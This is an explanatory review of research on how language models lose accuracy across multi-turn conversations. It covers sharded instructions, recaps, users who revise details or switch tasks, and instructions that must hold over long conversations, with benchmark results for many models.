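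Laban and Hayashi conclude that the models mostly lost reliability rather than ability. This conclusion depends partly on how they define aptitude, which is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over repeated runs. On four of the six tasks an answer scores either 0 or 100, so a model that solves a problem in only three runs out of ten still has perfect aptitude on it. The small loss in aptitude therefore shows that the models could still do most of the tasks some of the time.

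### Two pieces are enough, and low temperature doesn't help

To test whether models do better when a task is split into fewer, larger pieces, the researchers took 31 complex instructions with eight shards each and merged the shards into versions with one to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with everything in one message, 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 32 points with one piece to 45 with two and 65 with three, then fell to between 53 and 59 with more.

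Laban and Hayashi take this to mean that the number of pieces matters little once there is more than one. That fits GPT-4o-mini better than GPT-4o, whose unreliability kept rising with more pieces. The instructions were also harder than those in the main experiment, most of which had three to five shards. Splitting a simple request in two may hurt performance less.

Another possible remedy is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. With everything in one message, setting it to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points. In sharded conversations, setting it to zero for both the assistant and the simulated user cut unreliability from 41.0 points at the normal setting to 29.7. Even at zero, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change a token. In a conversation, one different token early on can change the user's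 next message and the replies that follow.

### Four explanations from the transcripts

One published conversation shows several of the problems. The simulated user asks Llama-3.1-8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries. Without waiting for details, the model makes up four pastries, including a chocolate croissant and a hazelnut tiramisu strip, and counts their calories. Over several turns, the user then explains that Andrew made 200 mini cinnamon rolls and 300 mini blueberry muffins. The model adds these to its list and keeps revising the made-up items. Its last answer is 45,000 calories, which covers only the muffins, while the correct total is 85,000.

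The first explanation is that models answer too early. In the Python and mathematics tasks, models averaged 30.9 when they made their first attempt in the first fifth of a conversation's turns and 64.4 when they waited until the last fifth. The researchers didn't force any model to wait, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the problems where models guess early and those where they wait. When the researchers told GPT-4o that the user might not give all the information at once and that it could ask for clarification, its average rose only from 59.1 to 60.2.

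Models also build on their earlier wrong answers. Their answers got longer with each attempt, and the final ones were 20–300% longer than in the single-turn conditions. Even correct Python programs were 27% longer in sharded conversations, probably because they contained code left over from earlier guesses.

Models also make less use of information from the middle turns. This shows in the summarising task, where each turn brings new documents and the model has to cite the ones it uses. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from the latest turn and 13% to those from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third.

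The last explanation is that long replies hurt performance. The researchers sorted each model's ten conversations about an instruction by the length of its replies. On five of the six tasks, all but tool calls, the conversations with the shortest replies scored 10–50% better than those with the longest. Laban and Hayashi suspect that longer replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said. This is a reasonable guess, but a model may also write more when it is having trouble with a problem.

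### How far recaps help

If scattered information were the whole problem, repeating it in one place should solve it. The researchers tried this with two models on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers:

| Condition | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Concatenated | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Sharded | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Sharded, then a recap | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Snowball | 65.3 | 61.8 |

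The recap recovered about half of what GPT-4o had lost, and the snowball condition recovered about a fifth. An application could use the snowball method throughout a conversation, but a recap requires knowing which turn is the last.

GPT-4o scores 14 points lower after a recap than on the concatenated version, even though it has just read a complete list of the shards in both cases. The main difference is that the recap follows a conversation that includes the model's own failed answers. This fits the idea that models rely too much on their earlier attempts. It also supports the researchers' advice that users whose conversation has gone wrong should ask the model to gather everything they have told it, then start a new conversation with that text.

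### Do models lose track, or misread the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, explain the same results differently. They argue that models in conversation can still carry out the task but fail to work out what the user wants. People write short, ambiguous messages, and two people may mean different things by the same words. A model trained to be helpful fills the gaps with whatever an average user would want. Liu and colleagues consider this a sensible strategy, since a model that kept asking questions would annoy people. The simulated user makes the problem worse because it never objects to a wrong assumption, and the model may treat its silence as agreement.

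A mediator is a second language model that reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request for the assistant to answer. To prepare the mediator, another model compared failed conversations with successful single-turn prompts for the same tasks and wrote rules for interpreting the user. GPT-5.2 averaged 91.1 with full instructions, 48.5 when they arrived in pieces, and 72.6 when they arrived in pieces and the mediator rewrote them. (The paper prints 92.7 for full instructions, but its four task scores average 91.1.) GPT-4o-mini scored 86.9, 53.6 and 73.9 in the same three conditions.

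Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system that stores and retrieves facts about the user, its sharded score rose by only 3 points, and a summary of the conversation added 1. A confusing order isn't the explanation either, since GPT-4o-mini's scores stayed close to those in the original experiment when they put the shards in a logical order.

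Liu and colleagues' more theoretical claim is weaker. They argue that larger models and better training can't solve the problem alone, because the missing information isn't in the conversation. That is true after Jay's first message, but by the last turn the simulated user has supplied every shard, and models still fail. Liu and colleagues accept that the facts are usually there by then and that the model applies them incorrectly. Their mediator also recovers much of the request from the same conversation. They support the claim with a relative loss of about 60% that hardly varies between models, but this figure appears to be the share of performance the models kept in the original results, not the share they lost.

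The mediator experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. One of its rules was to collect facts only from the user's messages and ignore the assistant's replies. This clarifies the request, but it also removes the wrong answers that Laban and Hayashi blame. The experiment also doesn't test whether models misread individual people's habits, because a single kind of simulated user produced all the conversations.

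Later work suggests that training can help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) describes teaching models to hold back while information is still arriving, and then to answer as they would have if everything had come in one message. The correct answers used in training came only from the models' own single-turn responses. This training largely closed the gap for the five models tested, although the simulated user was cooperative and never took anything back. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) proposes a related approach that rewards a model both for correct answers and for abstaining.

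### When the rewording does the damage

Many assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation*, tested sharding on ten models, both with seven search methods and with no search. They used 750 questions that require combining facts from several documents. In one, the model must say when a Real Housewives series started, given only that the series is the one from the largest city in the state where the radio station WEKL broadcasts. They ran 1.5 million simulated conversations and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its word overlap with the correct answer.

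The average fell from 43.6 with the full question to 38.5 with shards, a relative loss of about 12%. Part of this loss, the difference between the full and concatenated scores, comes from rewording the question. The rest, the difference between the concatenated and sharded scores, comes from spreading the question over several turns.

Averaged over the search methods, rewording the question lowered scores by about 5.8 points, and spreading it over several turns raised them by about 0.6. With BM25, which matches keywords, rewording lowered scores by 11.7 points because BM25 found fewer of the right documents with the new wording. The extra turns then raised scores by 5.2 points, since each turn started another search. With HippoRAG, which first picks out the names in a question, rewording lowered scores by only 1.4 points, but the extra turns lowered them by another 3.4. Without any search,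 rewording lowered scores by 2.5 points and the extra turns lowered them by another 1.5.

Without the concatenated condition, a tester would have blamed the conversation for the whole loss. The shards contained awkward phrases like "that place is the largest state of a certain region", so the loss from rewording may be larger than it would be with natural messages. The conversation also hurt performance, though the repeated searches partly hid this. Even when the searches found every needed document in both the full and sharded versions, the sharded answers scored 11.6 points lower, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of rewording from that of multiple turns.

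The average score of one model, Gemma-4-31B, fell only slightly, from 44.3 to 43.6. But its unreliability nearly doubled, from 7.6 to 15.0 points, because its good runs improved while its bad runs got worse. Across all ten models with search, unreliability rose by 47% and aptitude barely changed, much as in the original study. This pattern did not hold without search, where good and bad runs declined by about the same amount and unreliability stayed level.

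Recaps also worked better than in the original study, at least for some search methods. A recap closed 92–123% of the gap between the sharded and full scores with the three methods that extract names or keywords first, and 7–39% with the other four. Handa and Azad explain that a recap helps only if it works as a search query.

### Newer models still lose points

In February 2026, The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reported that Laban's team had repeated the test on newer models. Scores dropped by an average of 33%, compared with 39% in the earlier test, and some models lost only 10–20% in Python. The 39% was relative to scores on the full version, but the article describes the 33% as relative to scores on the concatenated version. If so, the improvement is smaller than it looks, because the 15 older models' scores dropped by about 36% relative to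 the concatenated version.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) reports gaps of 13.7 points for Luna, a recent OpenAI model, 16.4 for Grok, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek and 22.4 for Qwen. GPT-4o lost 28 points on average in the original experiment, so the result depends on the set-up as well as the model. In the mediator study, GPT-5.2 fell 43 points, more than the much older GPT-4o-mini. Progress has been uneven, and a model's release date is a poor guide to how much its score will drop.

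### Would real users see larger falls?

Laban and Hayashi ask readers to treat their experiment as a stress test, and say its simulated conversations don't represent real ones. The experiment covers only English text and tasks with checkable answers. They expect larger losses in real use because their simulated user never misunderstands a term, wanders off topic or gives up, and always supplies everything the model needs. The model also gets several tries and is scored on the best one.

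Real users also differ from the simulated one in ways that could help the model. According to *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), people reveal 56% of their task on average in the first message, while a sharded conversation may open with no usable facts. The two-piece experiment suggests that models are still unreliable when they get half the information at the start. People also repeat 38.8% of the parts of their task at some point, which the simulated user's instructions forbid. The snowball condition shows that repetition helps somewhat.

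People also point out mistakes, and *PersonaForge* (2026) finds that users did so explicitly in 38.7% of multi-turn sessions with AI agents. Andrew's simulated friend let the model keep counting imaginary croissants, but a real person would probably have corrected it. On the other hand, real users sometimes change what they want partway through, which the sharded user never does.

Medical questions from real patients partly test whether models lose more in real use. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 on the patient's first question to 59.0 on the next one, and GPT-4o's from 58.2 to 50.2. These are relative falls of 22% and 14%, both well below 39%. But the follow-up is a different question and may be harder, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Losses could plausibly be larger in real use when people drift off topic or change their minds, but this is doubtful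 when they repeat themselves and correct the model. A proper test would have real users bring their own tasks, and would also give the same model a complete written version of each task.

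## What happens when the user changes their mind or switches task?

The designer with the late brochure corrected one of the facts she had supplied, then dropped the email in favour of a phone call. The sharding experiment doesn't cover either kind of change, because its simulated user never takes anything back. A model there can treat every user message as still true and add up the facts. When users change their minds, the model has to work out which of their earlier statements still apply.

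Two studies from 2026 test this with tasks that a program can grade. Tack and colleagues built conversations in which the user adds details, corrects them and moves on to other tasks. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, by Chen, Chen and colleagues, compares what happens when a user suggests a change and then accepts or rejects it. Both teams found large losses, but their results differed widely when the user only supplied details.

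### A task and its details

Tack and colleagues describe a user's intent at each turn by the task, its details, a record of which details the user has revealed so far, and the correct answer. They call the task a function and the details its arguments, as in programming. If a user wants a vegan restaurant in New York but has mentioned only the city, the function is finding a restaurant, the arguments are "New York" and "vegan", and only "New York" is revealed.

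The intent, or the model's view of it, can then change in three ways:

- The user reveals a detail by saying "I am vegan". What the user wants stays the same, and the model only has to add the new fact.
- The user revises a detail, from New York to Brooklyn. The model has to stop using the old value.
- The user switches task, from finding a restaurant to booking a table. "Brooklyn" and "vegan" still apply, although the user doesn't repeat them.

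### Building the conversation backwards

If testers wrote such conversations from scratch, they would also have to write and check a correct answer for each one. Tack and colleagues avoid this by making an item from an existing benchmark what the user wants at the end, then inventing earlier turns that lead up to it. Whatever happened before, the model's last reply should solve the original item, so the benchmark's own verifier (its automatic check of correctness) can grade it.

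Suppose the item is to book a table at a vegan restaurant in Brooklyn. GPT 5.1 first separates the task (booking) from the details (vegan, Brooklyn). It then invents a wrong value for one detail, such as New York, which the user can correct later. It also invents an earlier task that shares some details and leads naturally to the booking, such as finding a restaurant. A program puts these events in order. The user asks for a restaurant in New York, adds that she is vegan, corrects the place to Brooklyn, and finally asks the assistant to book a table. Her last message contains neither detail, but by then she wants exactly what the original item asked for. (New York and Brooklyn are the researchers' illustration. Their instructions for search questions would reject this pair, because Brooklyn is part of New York and a correction has to contradict the earlier value.)

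The program always places a wrong value before its correction, and lets the user switch tasks only after revealing every detail of the current one. GPT 5.1 also checks that the extracted task has the same answer as the original item, and that details invented for an earlier task don't change the final answer. In most of the tests, templates produce the user's messages, with stock openings such as "One more thing", so no number or name gets lost in rewording. No people took part in these checks, so some conversations might leave a human reader unsure which details still apply.

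### Task switches usually cost the most

The researchers tested nine models on 200 arithmetic problems from GSM8K, 100 questions from BIRD-SQL that the model must turn into database queries, 100 research questions from BrowseComp+ that require repeated searches, and 50 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The main test has six transitions, two of each kind, over as many as seven turns.

Every model lost between 16 and 22 points on arithmetic. GPT 5.5 dropped from 99.0 to 80.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro from 98.0 to 82.0, and Mistral Large 3 from 95.5 to 73.5. The losses varied more on database queries, from 3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 23 for DeepSeek V3.2.

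Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of transition separately. These are GPT 5.5's scores:

| What the user does | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everything in one message | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Reveals two details | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Revises two details | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Switches task twice | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Does all six | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

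Switching tasks lowered scores the most on arithmetic and database queries, and GPT 5.1 showed the same pattern. On the search questions, however, GPT 5.5 lost 19 points when the user only revealed details, more than it lost after all six transitions. The samples are small, so small differences in the table could be due to chance. For example, GPT 5.5 rose to 90 on SWE-bench Verified by fixing two more bugs.

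Making a conversation longer doesn't by itself lower scores. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0 on arithmetic in four-turn conversations with one transition of each kind. It scored 87.5 when the user repeated earlier messages to make seven turns, but 82.0 when the three extra turns contained new transitions. Models also did worse when the user revealed or revised something after a switch than when the conversation ended straight after it. In the longer conversations, they had to combine details from before the switch with changes made after it.

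Two switches and two corrections within seven messages is a lot. Users changed their goal in fewer than one in ten of the coding sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected. The six-transition scores therefore come from a demanding conversation, and a typical one would probably lower scores less.

### A perfect recap helps, but not fully

A model could fail because it misunderstands what the user now wants, or because it understands but still gets the task wrong. To distinguish these, Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1 after each turn of the arithmetic conversations to state what the user currently wanted. A judge model then compared its answer with the true intent. GPT 5.1 was right 98% of the time in conversations where the user revealed two details and 96% in those with two revisions, but only 82% in those with two task switches. So on arithmetic, the model often seems to lose track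 of the task itself.

They also tried two kinds of reminder with GPT 5.5 on database queries. The simpler one tells the model to list all applicable conditions before it answers. The other, called an oracle recap, states the current task and every revealed detail, with corrections already made. For example, when the user says she wants a count instead of a list, the recap adds that she means female customers born before 1950 in the Sokolov district.

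The oracle recap raised GPT 5.5's score from 65 to 75 after task switches. But in every scenario, the model still scored below its single-turn score of 80. As with the recaps in the sharding experiment, a complete statement of the task didn't fully make up for the earlier conversation, which here also contained outdated requests.

More reasoning made little difference. GPT 5.1 scored 82.0 on the arithmetic conversations with reasoning and 83.0 without. Training on similar conversations helped. After fewer than 50 steps of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its final answers are correct, the small Qwen3-4B model improved from 64 to 76 on these conversations. Its single-turn score rose from 94 to 95.

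### Why some coding agents scored zero

On SWE-bench Verified, the six transitions cut GPT 5.1's score from 72% to zero, Grok 4.20's from 84% to zero and Mistral Large 3's from 56% to zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell only from 86% to 84%.

Three capable models could score zero without misunderstanding every request, because Tack and colleagues limited most agents to 100 tool calls per turn, such as file searches, edits and test runs. Some agents reached this limit before they had finished, having used nearly all their calls to explore the code and fewer than 4% to edit or run it. GPT 5.1 fixed 50% of the bugs when the user only revealed details and 62% when the user only revised them, but it scored zero in every scenario that included task switches.

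The researchers gave Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 a higher limit of 200 calls because they reached the lower limit more easily. DeepSeek V3.2 then scored 76% with and without the transitions. GPT 5.1 might have done much better with the same limit, so these results can't be used to rank the models.

### Mentioning a change and then rejecting it

In the conversations that Tack and colleagues used, users never withdraw a correction, but real users sometimes suggest a change and then decide against it. Chen and colleagues built the Intent-Eval benchmark to compare the two cases on the same tasks. It contains 414 tasks from the original sharding experiment, covering arithmetic, Python code, database queries and tool calls.

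In one of them, a chef buys four bags of onions, each weighing 50 pounds, at $1.50 a pound, and the model must work out the total. A simulated user reveals the goal, the number of bags, the weight and the price, one at a time. Once the user has mentioned the four bags, the conversation continues in one of four ways:

- Nothing unusual happens, and the user goes on to the weight and price. The answer is $300.
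- The user asks two neutral questions about the number of bags, such as how it enters the calculation. The answer is still $300.
- The user suggests two bags instead of four, then rejects the idea. The answer is still $300.
- The user suggests two bags and accepts the change. The answer becomes $150.

Chen and colleagues scored only the last reply. They tested eight models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows the average scores. The figures for each type of task are calculated from the published results for each model.

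| | One message | In pieces | With neutral questions | Change accepted | Change rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 93.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 | 57.3 | 53.0 |
| Code | 86.9 | 74.8 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 65.0 |
| Database queries | 91.5 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 31.8 |
| Tool calls | 94.8 | 45.6 | 41.5 | 41.8 | 40.9 |
| All 414 tasks | 91.7 | 55.4 | 51.0 | 49.9 | 47.4 |

Giving the task in pieces causes by far the largest drop in score. A suggested change lowers the score by another 5.6 points if the user accepts it and 8.1 if the user rejects it, even though a user who rejects the change ends up wanting what she wanted before. Models averaged 90.9 when they received the revised tasks directly, so those tasks aren't harder in themselves.

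The overall loss from neutral questions varied widely by task. These questions lowered scores by 12 points on code but only 2 on arithmetic, and made no difference on database queries. Most of the loss on code came from Gemma 4, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, which each dropped by 22 to 31 points, while GPT-5.6 Luna dropped by one. Accepted and rejected changes did no more harm on code than neutral questions did. Arithmetic gives clearer evidence that a change of mind itself causes problems.

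These problems also occur within a single message, where they lower scores about as much as they do in a conversation. In another test, Chen and colleagues put the complete task, the suggested change and the user's decision into one message. Scores fell to 85.1 when the user accepted the change and 84.2 when she rejected it, about 6 and 8 points below the scores for the same task stated directly.

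### Do models treat everything mentioned as still in force?

Chen and colleagues suggest that models confuse what the user has mentioned with what the user still wants. In one example, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and the model must calculate how much more Jairus earns after 20 tasks each. The user suggested raising his rate to $0.90, then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6. In a budget problem, Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake and kept a car payment at 20% of a paycheck after the user had accepted a change to 21%.

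Models sometimes solved a task in the plain conversation but got it wrong after a suggested change. Across ten models, when the change was rejected, 59.6% of these new errors contained the rejected value or name. When the change was accepted, 31.0% contained the old value or name.

This fits the explanation for rejected changes, but it covers fewer than a third of the new errors after accepted changes. The check also searches the whole reply, including explanations and code comments, so it would count a reply that mentioned the rejected value only to say that it no longer applied. It would help to know how often correct replies contain the same material, because the evidence for the explanation is much stronger if they rarely do.

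Accuracy falls further when the user changes their mind repeatedly. The study added up to four rounds in which the user suggested a different change and then rejected it. After the last round, accuracy averaged over four models was 20.8 points below the plain conversation. Four rounds of neutral questions lowered it by 8.1 points. When the neutral questions came after a single decision instead, four rounds lowered accuracy by about 3 more points, so the models didn't recover as the conversation moved on.

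### Training a model on what still applies

Chen and colleagues also propose a training method, Intent-OPSD, that uses two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher, which never changes, receives the task as one complete message that already reflects the user's decision, with four bags if she rejected the change and two if she accepted it. The student receives the whole conversation and writes an answer.

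Both copies calculate the probability of each possible next token at every point in the student's answer. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, so the student learns to continue as though it had received the clean version of the task. The student is never given the correct answer. Training uses only tasks that the teacher can solve in both the original and revised forms. After training, the student needs neither the teacher nor the clean version.

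They tried this on four fairly small models. Average accuracy over the four kinds of conversation rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. With ordinary fine-tuning, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's correct answers, it reached 47.4%.

The method helped least with rejected changes:

| Conversation | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| In pieces, no change | 46.1 | 55.6 | 59.4 |
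| With neutral questions | 42.7 | 51.8 | 55.6 |
| Change accepted | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.9 |
| Change rejected | 31.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 |

Before training, these models scored about 15 points lower in conversations with a rejected change than in plain conversations. After training, the gap was about 21 points, because scores in plain conversations improved more. On arithmetic with rejected changes, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 37.9 to 23.3. The training mostly makes models better at handling tasks in pieces, and does less to reduce the confusion it was meant to address.

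### Why do the two studies disagree about revealing details?

In the tests by Tack and colleagues, GPT 5.1 lost one point on arithmetic when the user merely revealed details, and GPT 5.5 lost three. In those by Chen and colleagues, the eight models lost an average of 29.5 points on arithmetic. Both teams took their problems from GSM8K. Their set-ups differ in several ways:

| | Tack and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
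|---|---|---|
| User messages | three | one for each piece, such as four for the onions |
| First message | the task and at least one detail | the goal only |
| Last message | only what is new | only what is new |
| Wording | templates that keep every value | short paraphrases by a model |
| Reply that counts | the last | the last |
| Reasoning | default level, medium where there is a choice | default settings, up to 4,096 tokens per reply including reasoning |
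| Models | GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.5 | mostly small or cheaper models |

Some of these can't explain the gap, because both teams scored only the last reply and neither restated the task in the last message. Paraphrasing probably isn't the main cause either. Chen and colleagues checked more than 2,300 messages by hand and found that 98.6% of those meant to reveal a piece of the task did so properly. At that rate, a conversation that reveals the task in four pieces would lose something about 5% of the time.

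Reasoning also seems unlikely to be the explanation, because GPT 5.1 did about as well without it. However, Tack and colleagues compared the two on conversations with all six transitions, not on ones where the user only reveals details.

The first message is a more promising explanation. In Intent-Eval, as in the original sharding experiment, the first message contains only the goal, so a model that answers immediately has to invent the numbers. A model that starts with the task and some of the real details has less to invent. The number of pieces the task is split into may also matter, although Laban and Hayashi found that two pieces were enough to make the much older GPT-4o unreliable.

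Model size probably contributes. Tack and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 nano's score fell far more over the six transitions than those of larger models in the same family, despite nearly the same single-turn score. The test set-up may matter too. Both teams tested a version of Qwen3-4B on arithmetic. It scored 64 after all six transitions in Tack and colleagues' study, but only 54 in the other study, where the user just revealed details. This is only a hint, because the two versions may differ.

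GPT-5.6 Luna's results are better evidence about the set-up. The model lost about 30 points in Intent-Eval when tasks came in pieces, but only 13.7 in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, which uses tasks from the same collection and also scores the last reply. The 13.7-point loss is across six types of task, two of which Intent-Eval leaves out. Even if all of it came from the four shared types, their average loss would be only about 21 points.

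The scores for tool calls and database queries in Intent-Eval also look strange. When tool-call tasks were given in pieces, Llama-3.1-8B, released in 2024, scored 55.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 51.0. On database queries, five very different models each got 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks right. This suggests that something other than ability is limiting the scores.

For tool calls, the cause may be that only the last reply is graded. One task asks for the areas of three gardens, which requires three calls. A model that makes each call as soon as it has the measurements may include only the third in its last reply, and fail because the verifier requires all three. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* offers some support for this. Replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged" raised scores on tool calls by 22 points, but lowered scores on code by 13. This explanation doesn't work for arithmetic,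 though, where the last reply needs only one number.

It therefore seems that giving details gradually can still hurt models released in 2026, and that the loss depends heavily on how the test reveals the details. We can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the models and how much from the first message, the number of pieces or the wording. Running GPT 5.1 on the Intent-Eval conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna on the ones from Tack and colleagues, would answer much of this question.

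### Coding agents and newer models

Changing a requirement may do less harm if an agent sees every change before it starts work. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 combinations of model and agent software on five programming tasks. Each task came either as one clear request or as a history of messages that led to the same final requirements. In some histories, the user repeated a requirement, gave it in parts, replaced it or cancelled it. Agents succeeded 78.8% of the time with the direct request and 78.7% on average with the histories.

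The researchers also stress that in 35 of the 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct request, it failed with at least one of the four histories. But agents vary from run to run, and one with a 90% chance of success on every version would still fail at least one of four further attempts about a third of the time. Repeated requirements caused more failures than replaced or cancelled ones, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of users changing their minds in particular.

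*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models in this area. A simulated developer asks an agent to fix bugs over several turns. The developer may describe the problem vaguely in one message and clearly in the next, and may guess the wrong cause. An agent earns 1 point for fixing a bug in the first turn, less for each further turn it needs, and nothing if it runs out of turns. When the developer varied in this way instead of always being clear and correct, GPT-6 Astra's average score fell from 0.656 to 0.580 and Claude Opus 5's from 0.688 to 0.668, while Kimi K3's rose from 0.428 to 0.470. The bug stays the same throughout, so these scores measure how agents cope with a user who is unclear or mistaken, not with one who wants something new.

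*ToolTurns* comes closer to a change of task, because its users make follow-up requests that depend on the conversation so far. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 74.7% of opening requests and 68.6% of second follow-ups. Grading may explain part of the drop, because the judge model doesn't have the tool results from earlier requests and may fail to identify where reused information came from.

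## How well do models keep to earlier context in a long conversation?

As a conversation gets longer, the model may drop an instruction from the first message, lose track of a fact, damage a document it has edited many times, or give in to a user who keeps disagreeing. These problems can occur even if the user never changes their mind. A single-turn benchmark can't detect them because they depend on earlier turns.

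As a conversation goes on, the text gets longer, the number of turns goes up, and the history contains more of the model's own replies, including its mistakes. Each of these changes could cause a failure, and they can vary separately. Pasting in a 60-page report and asking one question gives the model a long text in a single turn, while sending twenty short messages about dinner creates many turns with little text. A wrong answer in the first reply can also lead to a mistake in the second, when the conversation is still short.

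In most tests of long conversations, the amount of text, the number of turns and the number of mistakes all increase together. To find the cause, a tester has to change one of these and keep the other two the same.

### Instructions that should hold throughout

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande et al., 2025) contains 273 conversations of up to ten turns, each with a fixed history. In 69 of them, the user's first message sets a rule for the rest of the conversation. For example, a user organising a children's film festival asks the assistant never to suggest films rated 15 or 18 in the UK. The user later asks for historical films about different cultures without repeating the rule, and a reply that includes a film rated 15 fails.

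The other conversations test related skills. In one, a man asks for help choosing a restaurant and mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy. He then asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home, and the assistant has to leave out nuts without a reminder.

For each conversation, a person wrote a yes-or-no question about the final reply, such as whether any recipe in it contains nuts. A judge model then answered the question without seeing the conversation. Its answers matched those of experienced human raters 93% of the time. When judge models instead read the whole conversation and assessed the reply without such a question, they matched the raters only 36% of the time, possibly because they had trouble with the same tests.

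The best of the six models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 41.4% of the conversations. Language models wrote the first drafts of these conversations, designed to make an assistant fail, and the researchers kept only those that at least three of the same six models failed. The score therefore doesn't estimate how often models fail to follow earlier instructions in ordinary use.

Scores have since gone up. Scale Labs, which runs the leaderboard, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 65.7, GPT 5.1 Thinking at 63.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking at 59.0. For newer models, Scale Labs has results on a spoken version of the test, where Gemini 4 Argon scores 58.4, compared with 92.2 on a hard set of programming tasks. Speech adds difficulties, so the spoken score doesn't show how well Gemini 4 Argon would do on the written version.

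The conversations in MultiChallenge average five turns and about 1,230 words, a small fraction of what these models can read at once. The failures must have more to do with what the conversations contain, or with the turns that separate a rule from the request it applies to, since the conversations are too short to exceed that limit.

### What happens over 50 turns

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested how well models follow instructions over 50 turns. They extracted 1,446 instructions, such as "Don't use any pronouns," from real conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M. They left out instructions that models would usually follow anyway, that suit only certain tasks, or that judge models couldn't agree on. A language model wrote the user's questions in advance, based on the daily activities of 200 invented people. The tested model wrote all the replies, so its own successes and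 failures became part of the conversation history.

Accuracy here is the share of replies that follow every instruction in force. The table shows how far accuracy fell between the first turn and the fiftieth, both on average across all 11 models and for the best one, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

| Instructions | Average fall | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|
| One, given at the start | 26% | 11–12% |
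| Three, given at the start | 38% | 25% |
| Three, added one at a time | 63% | 40% |
| Added and replaced at random | 27% | 9% |

(The paper's abstract gives smaller falls, which appear to be those of the best model.)

Part of the 63% fall occurs because the task gets harder during the conversation, as the model starts with one instruction and ends with three. But average accuracy ended up lower than in conversations with all three instructions from the start, so models seem to follow instructions less reliably when the user spreads them out.

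In another set of conversations, a new instruction replaced the old one every five or ten turns. Each time, average accuracy returned to about its first-turn level, even after 40 turns. Models can therefore still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation, and the instruction's age seems to matter more than the conversation's length. But accuracy often fell faster after a replacement than it had at the start, which suggests that the accumulated history also reduces accuracy somewhat.

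Some models may have failed because the instruction had been cut from the conversation. When a conversation outgrew a model's context window, the amount of text it can read at once, the researchers dropped the oldest turns. The cuts can't explain the 27% fall in the conversations with random changes, where the user had given every current instruction within the last 15 turns.

To see whether models break an instruction because it was given many turns earlier, a tester could repeat it in the latest message. If models then followed it as well at turn 50 as at turn 1, the length of the conversation would hardly matter in itself. A model might also break the instruction once and then copy its own mistake. To check this, a tester could replace the replies that broke the instruction with ones that followed it, and see whether the next reply improves.

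EvolIF, the benchmark that stops a conversation after three failures in a row, gives some evidence about what happens after a mistake. Jia and colleagues found that GPT-5's conversations lasted 19.3 turns on average, and that it met every current requirement in 14.1 of them. Its longest run without a mistake averaged 8.8 turns. Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeded in 11.4 of 16.4 turns. Mistral Large 3 had the shortest conversations and succeeded in 3.9 of 7.9 turns.

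GPT-5 succeeded in 73% of all its turns, but in only 29% of those that came straight after a failure. One mistake may lead to another, but the test's design exaggerates the difference. Every conversation ends with three failures in a row, and the second and third each count as a failed recovery. The requirement that caused the first failure may also still apply in the next turn, where it is just as hard to meet.

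Conversations ended most often around turns 4–5 and 11–12. Jia and colleagues see these points as limits on how much complexity models can handle. The earlier peak is partly a result of the test's rules, because no conversation can end before the third turn, so a model that struggles from the start will drop out soon after that.

### Facts from far back

Assistants may also need a fact from much earlier in a conversation, or from another session. *LongMemEval*, a 2024 benchmark, was an early test of this. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes it as measuring whether chat assistants can retain, retrieve and combine information.

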